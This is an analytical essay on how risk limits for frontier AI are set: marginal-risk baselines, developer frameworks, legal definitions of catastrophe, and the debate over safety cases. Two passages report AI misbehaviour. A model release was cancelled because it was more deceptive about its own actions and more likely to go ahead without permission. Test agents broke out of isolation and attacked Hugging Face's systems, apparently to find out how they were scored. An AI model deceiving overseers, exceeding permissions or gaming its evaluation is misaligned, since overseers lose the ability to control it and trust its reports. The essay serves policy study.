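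Setting a limit for each danger also doesn't set one for the total risk. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. AI developers generally assess each danger on its own. If a model had five independent dangers, each just within a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often gave no criteria for judging such a total, or left them implicit.

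### Choosing the level

Developers or regulators could copy a risk limit for AI from another industry, but the existing limits are very far apart. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, a probability above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. Differences between the activities may explain part of the gap, but an AI regulator could defend almost any figure by choosing a precedent that supports it.

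The alternative is to work out a level from the costs and benefits of AI, which involves three trade-offs. The first is between harms and benefits. Shipping regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit should outweigh one death. If an industry with a good safety record earned £10 billion and had ten deaths a year, the ratio would be £1 billion per death, and a type of ship that earned £5 billion a year would be allowed five deaths. Koessler and colleagues point out that this method would miss many of AI's benefits, since a scientific discovery may earn the AI developer very little. Revenue can also overstate the benefits, because it includes sales to people who use a model to harm others.

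The second trade-off is how much weight to give the cost of safeguards. An AI regulator could follow British practice and consider cost only for risks below a fixed limit, but it would still have to choose the limit.

The third choice is between false alarms and missed dangers. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and an estimate could be ten times too low, a cautious regulator would stop any model with an estimated risk above 1 in 100,000. That would catch most of the dangerous models, but it would also delay some safe ones and their benefits. A regulator more worried about losing those benefits would use a smaller margin. Better forecasts would reduce the harm from either choice, but regulators would still have to decide how large the margin should be.

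### Marginal risk

Cyberattacks happened before AI, so a developer can reasonably say that it is responsible only for the risk its model adds, known as marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues advise stating this risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The result depends on what the developer compares its model with. Suppose the yearly chance of a major cyberattack is 1% without AI. Five companies release equally capable models, one after another. Any one of these models is enough to raise the chance to 2%.

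| Baseline | Marginal risk of the first model | Marginal risk of each later model |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI models | 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point |
| The models available at its release | 1 percentage point | None |
| The other four models, after all five are out | None | None |

On the last baseline, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not change the chance of an attack, even though that chance would halve if all five withdrew theirs.

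The baseline can also drift. Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 0.2 percentage points to the risk from earlier models. If each adds 0.1 points, ten releases will raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 2% without any release breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They found that companies compare their models with human performance, the past, their own previous models and competitors' models.

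The British limits for the invented gas tank also count only the risk that the tank adds, but they compare it with a site that has no tank, so the owner can't defend a leaky tank by showing that the one next door leaks more. Comparison with a competitor's model is fairer for a company deciding alone, since it can't withdraw anyone else's model. A regulator who can stop all five models has no reason to take the other four as given when judging one.

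### What the current rules leave to developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's procedures and California's law all let the developer decide much of what counts as acceptable risk, but they constrain that decision in different ways.

| | Who decides what is acceptable | By what measure |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, before it assesses the model | Measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities |
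| Anthropic | Its chief executive and a senior safety officer, sometimes with its board and a trust | Whether the benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | The company, through safety reviews | Whether its safeguards are sufficient at each stage |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, which has to publish its approach | The developer's own thresholds for a catastrophe the law defines |

Companies can use the voluntary EU Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains. Signatories promise to state their criteria for accepting systemic risks and use them to decide whether to develop or release a model. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but have to do so in advance. This prevents a company from relaxing its standard after a bad test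 result, but not from choosing a lenient one at the start.

Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that approach in the third version of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in the company's own safety roadmap are not hard commitments either.

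Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are based on capability thresholds. One applies when AI could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, with consequences at least comparable to Covid-19. Another applies when AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Above each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer should have to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it gives no probability.

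Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks that explains whether the models' benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the safety officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This is a sensible precaution against the reasoning in the last row of the cyberattack table, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. An outside review is required only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers AI that has passed the research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need.

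OpenAI also started with capability thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could create new ones. Models at either level need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how much risk may remain, as "acceptably" does in a safety case.

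In September 2026, OpenAI described how a developer might make a safety case for training a new model, when nobody outside the company is using it yet. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thought this might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company was using safety cases by November. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee them.

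Under this approach, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. The decision was probably right, but it shows how a company can treat its baseline as a limit on acceptable risk. Whether a model is better or worse than the previous one doesn't determine whether it is acceptable.

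### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether people could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

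To locate the limits, OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. But the figure depends on the text and on how a developer divides it up, and it doesn't capture improvements from letting the model reason step by step. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures.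 Perplexity is also a less direct measure of harm than a capability threshold, since a model can predict text well whether or not anyone can misuse it.

OpenAI says that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but its proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. In an earlier blueprint for American law, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it wanted CAISI, a government body, to test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the international standards OpenAI wants would not automatically bring in licences or approvals either. Offshore oil operators, by contrast, can't start work until the regulator has accepted their safety case. If no public body can block a model, society's decision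 takes effect only when the developer agrees with it.

### How laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of several ways, such as through the model's help with a biological weapon or through a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

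Dividing California's $1 billion threshold by its threshold of 50 people gives $20 million per person. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with thresholds of 100 people and the same $1 billion, which gives $10 million. Amendments in 2026 brought New York's definition into line with California's, which doubled the ratio. These ratios do not show how legislators value a life, because either condition is enough by itself and a serious injury counts as much as a death. Legislators who meant the figures as prices would have added the two kinds of harm together. At $20 million per death, an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage would total $1.7 billion, yet it would meet neither condition.

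The definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how probable. "Material" may rule out far-fetched dangers, but a developer can't tell whether it covers a 1 in 10,000 chance or only a 1 in 100 chance. California's law requires large developers to publish how they assess and address catastrophic risks, but it doesn't forbid models above some level of risk. New York's original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed this prohibition, which would have given the courts a standard to interpret, as the British courts did with "reasonably practicable".

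Companies and researchers define catastrophic risk differently from the statutes. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the statutory definitions in separate documents. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, "systemic" covers both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition by Clymer and colleagues that involves thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which works out at very roughly $1 million per death. A company could therefore report a low catastrophic risk while saying little about the risk of an accident that kills 60 people.

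### Harms that don't kill anyone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

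No deaths were reported, so a calculation based only on the value of a prevented fatality would put the harm at zero. It would leave out the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, which accountants could at least estimate, and the discovery that the barriers around the agents did not hold. OpenAI responded by cutting its training systems off from the internet and monitoring its models more widely. The most important consequence may be that engineers should now assign a higher probability to a worse escape, which belongs in the estimate of future risk rather than in the harm counted for this incident.

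Other harms are hard to count at all. Ziosi and colleagues mention discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and the erosion of trust. If a model that screens job applicants rejects 1,000 qualified people because of their ethnicity, an analyst who adds up the lost wages will record no harm to someone who finds another job the next day, even though that person has still suffered an injustice. Britain's appraisal methods have the same gap, although it matters much less for a gas tank.

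A company can also exclude such harms through its choice of what to track. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. These criteria are reasonable for focusing on disasters, but a slow decline in people's trust in the news could fail at least two of them. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and handles it through other policies. That may work well enough, but a favourable result under the framework then doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable.

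### The case against developers choosing

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies, by setting their own risk limits, are deciding how many deaths are acceptable, and that this decision belongs to the public. They rely on Starr, the engineer who tried to infer acceptable risk from accident records. He held that in a democracy technical experts should only measure a risk, and that a society that lets them decide whether to accept it is behaving autocratically.

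Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how companies use the term "safety case". In ordinary engineering, someone first sets a limit and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. In Google DeepMind's framework, the target for how well safeguards should resist attack was itself "based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this reverses the order and lets the people making the argument choose what they have to prove. They are especially worried about military uses, where companies invoke a race with China to justify adopting AI before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

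Their complaint about independence is persuasive, but their history is oversimplified. Starr himself proposed an upper limit for nuclear power, an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per person, and a design target 10,000 times lower. Officials chose Britain's limits too. The public could comment and Parliament could object, which gave people more say than they have over a company's internal policy, but nobody voted on the 1 in 10,000 limit. Government limits differ from company policies partly in who proposes the number, but mostly in whether anyone without a financial interest can reject it.

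Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. They add the practical reason that companies have an incentive to underestimate risk once a release depends on the estimate. Using separate outside assessors for each step of an estimate would make it harder for companies to do so. In the biological example, one expert could estimate the number of attackers and another how much the model helps them, so that neither knew what answer would allow the release.

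### The case for letting them start

Regulators may not be ready to decide what risk is acceptable, either. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature understanding of AI's risks could take decades and that premature rules might be badly designed. He preferred that companies publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He wanted critics to focus less on how rigorous a commitment was and more on whether the company was revising it and answering its open questions.

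This is a good argument for starting with imperfect policies. Its weakness is that a company can also make a policy worse when it revises it. The third version of Anthropic's policy introduced regular risk reports, which are an improvement, but it also dropped the promise to keep Anthropic's own risks acceptable regardless of what other developers do. The frequency of updates therefore doesn't show whether a policy is improving.

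Anthropic's defence is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research and influence policy. OpenAI makes a related argument for common standards. It cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing training of its most capable models, a pause that began in September 2026, when it didn't know whether other companies were taking comparable precautions.

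The argument is strongest when a competitor is close behind and less careful. It is weaker when the competitors all reason the same way, because each then takes the others' recklessness as given. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that counting competitors' expected models in the baseline could have this effect. Anthropic tries to limit the problem by promising that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument for safety. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so it depends on the company's own judgment of its competitors.

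A joint agreement would deal with this more directly. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a shared standards body for early 2027. It could stop each company from using the others as an excuse. But all three would benefit from a lenient standard, and the people exposed to the risk would not be represented by default.

### "Reasonably practicable" and unlimited harm

Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, want AI developers to use more of its methods. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases instead begin when the model is finished and rely on testers having found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues would start the case before training, with choices such as whether to include material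 on dangerous viruses in the training data.

They also see a problem with calculating risk by multiplying probability by severity. The severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so a model with even a negligible chance of causing one seems to carry infinite risk. They propose using ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a developer could release the model once the cost of further precautions was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

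Comparing a precaution's cost with its benefit doesn't work if the severity of the catastrophe is infinite. Any measure that made the catastrophe even slightly less likely would have an infinite benefit, so its cost could never be disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every precaution that helped, including not releasing the model.

ALARP gives usable answers only if the harm is given a finite value. At HSE's value of a prevented fatality, preventing eight billion deaths would be worth about £18,000 trillion. If the risk were 1 in a billion, halving it would be worth about £9 million, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer could refuse a precaution that cost more than £90 million. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, halving it would be worth £9 trillion, and the developer could refuse almost no precaution. ALARP is therefore helpful when everyone already agrees that the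 risk is tiny, but people disagree about whether it is.

Feakins and colleagues make a more useful suggestion, which is to draw on the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective equipment. Each level sets a maximum failure rate, and equipment at the strictest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies also use numbered or named levels, but these mostly describe how capable a model is. If the levels also set a maximum failure rate for safeguards, outsiders could check whether a company had met it, at least for failures that testers can count.

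### Whether companies will make the case

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, meaning thorough arguments that the chance of an existential catastrophe is very low. He expected companies to proceed without such cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. A company that has to argue for safety may stop looking for danger, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

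Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development. Their reply answers the complaint about safety cases as a method but does not address the prediction about companies. A company short of time can write a poor safety case as easily as skip one.

Since then, OpenAI has adopted safety cases, paused training and cancelled a release, all of which cost it money. Anthropic, however, has moved closer to what Greenblatt predicted. It now recommends that the whole industry have strong arguments for safety, but won't promise that it will always wait until it has them itself. Neither company has committed to a stated probability of catastrophe, so an outsider can't tell how much assurance their arguments are supposed to provide.
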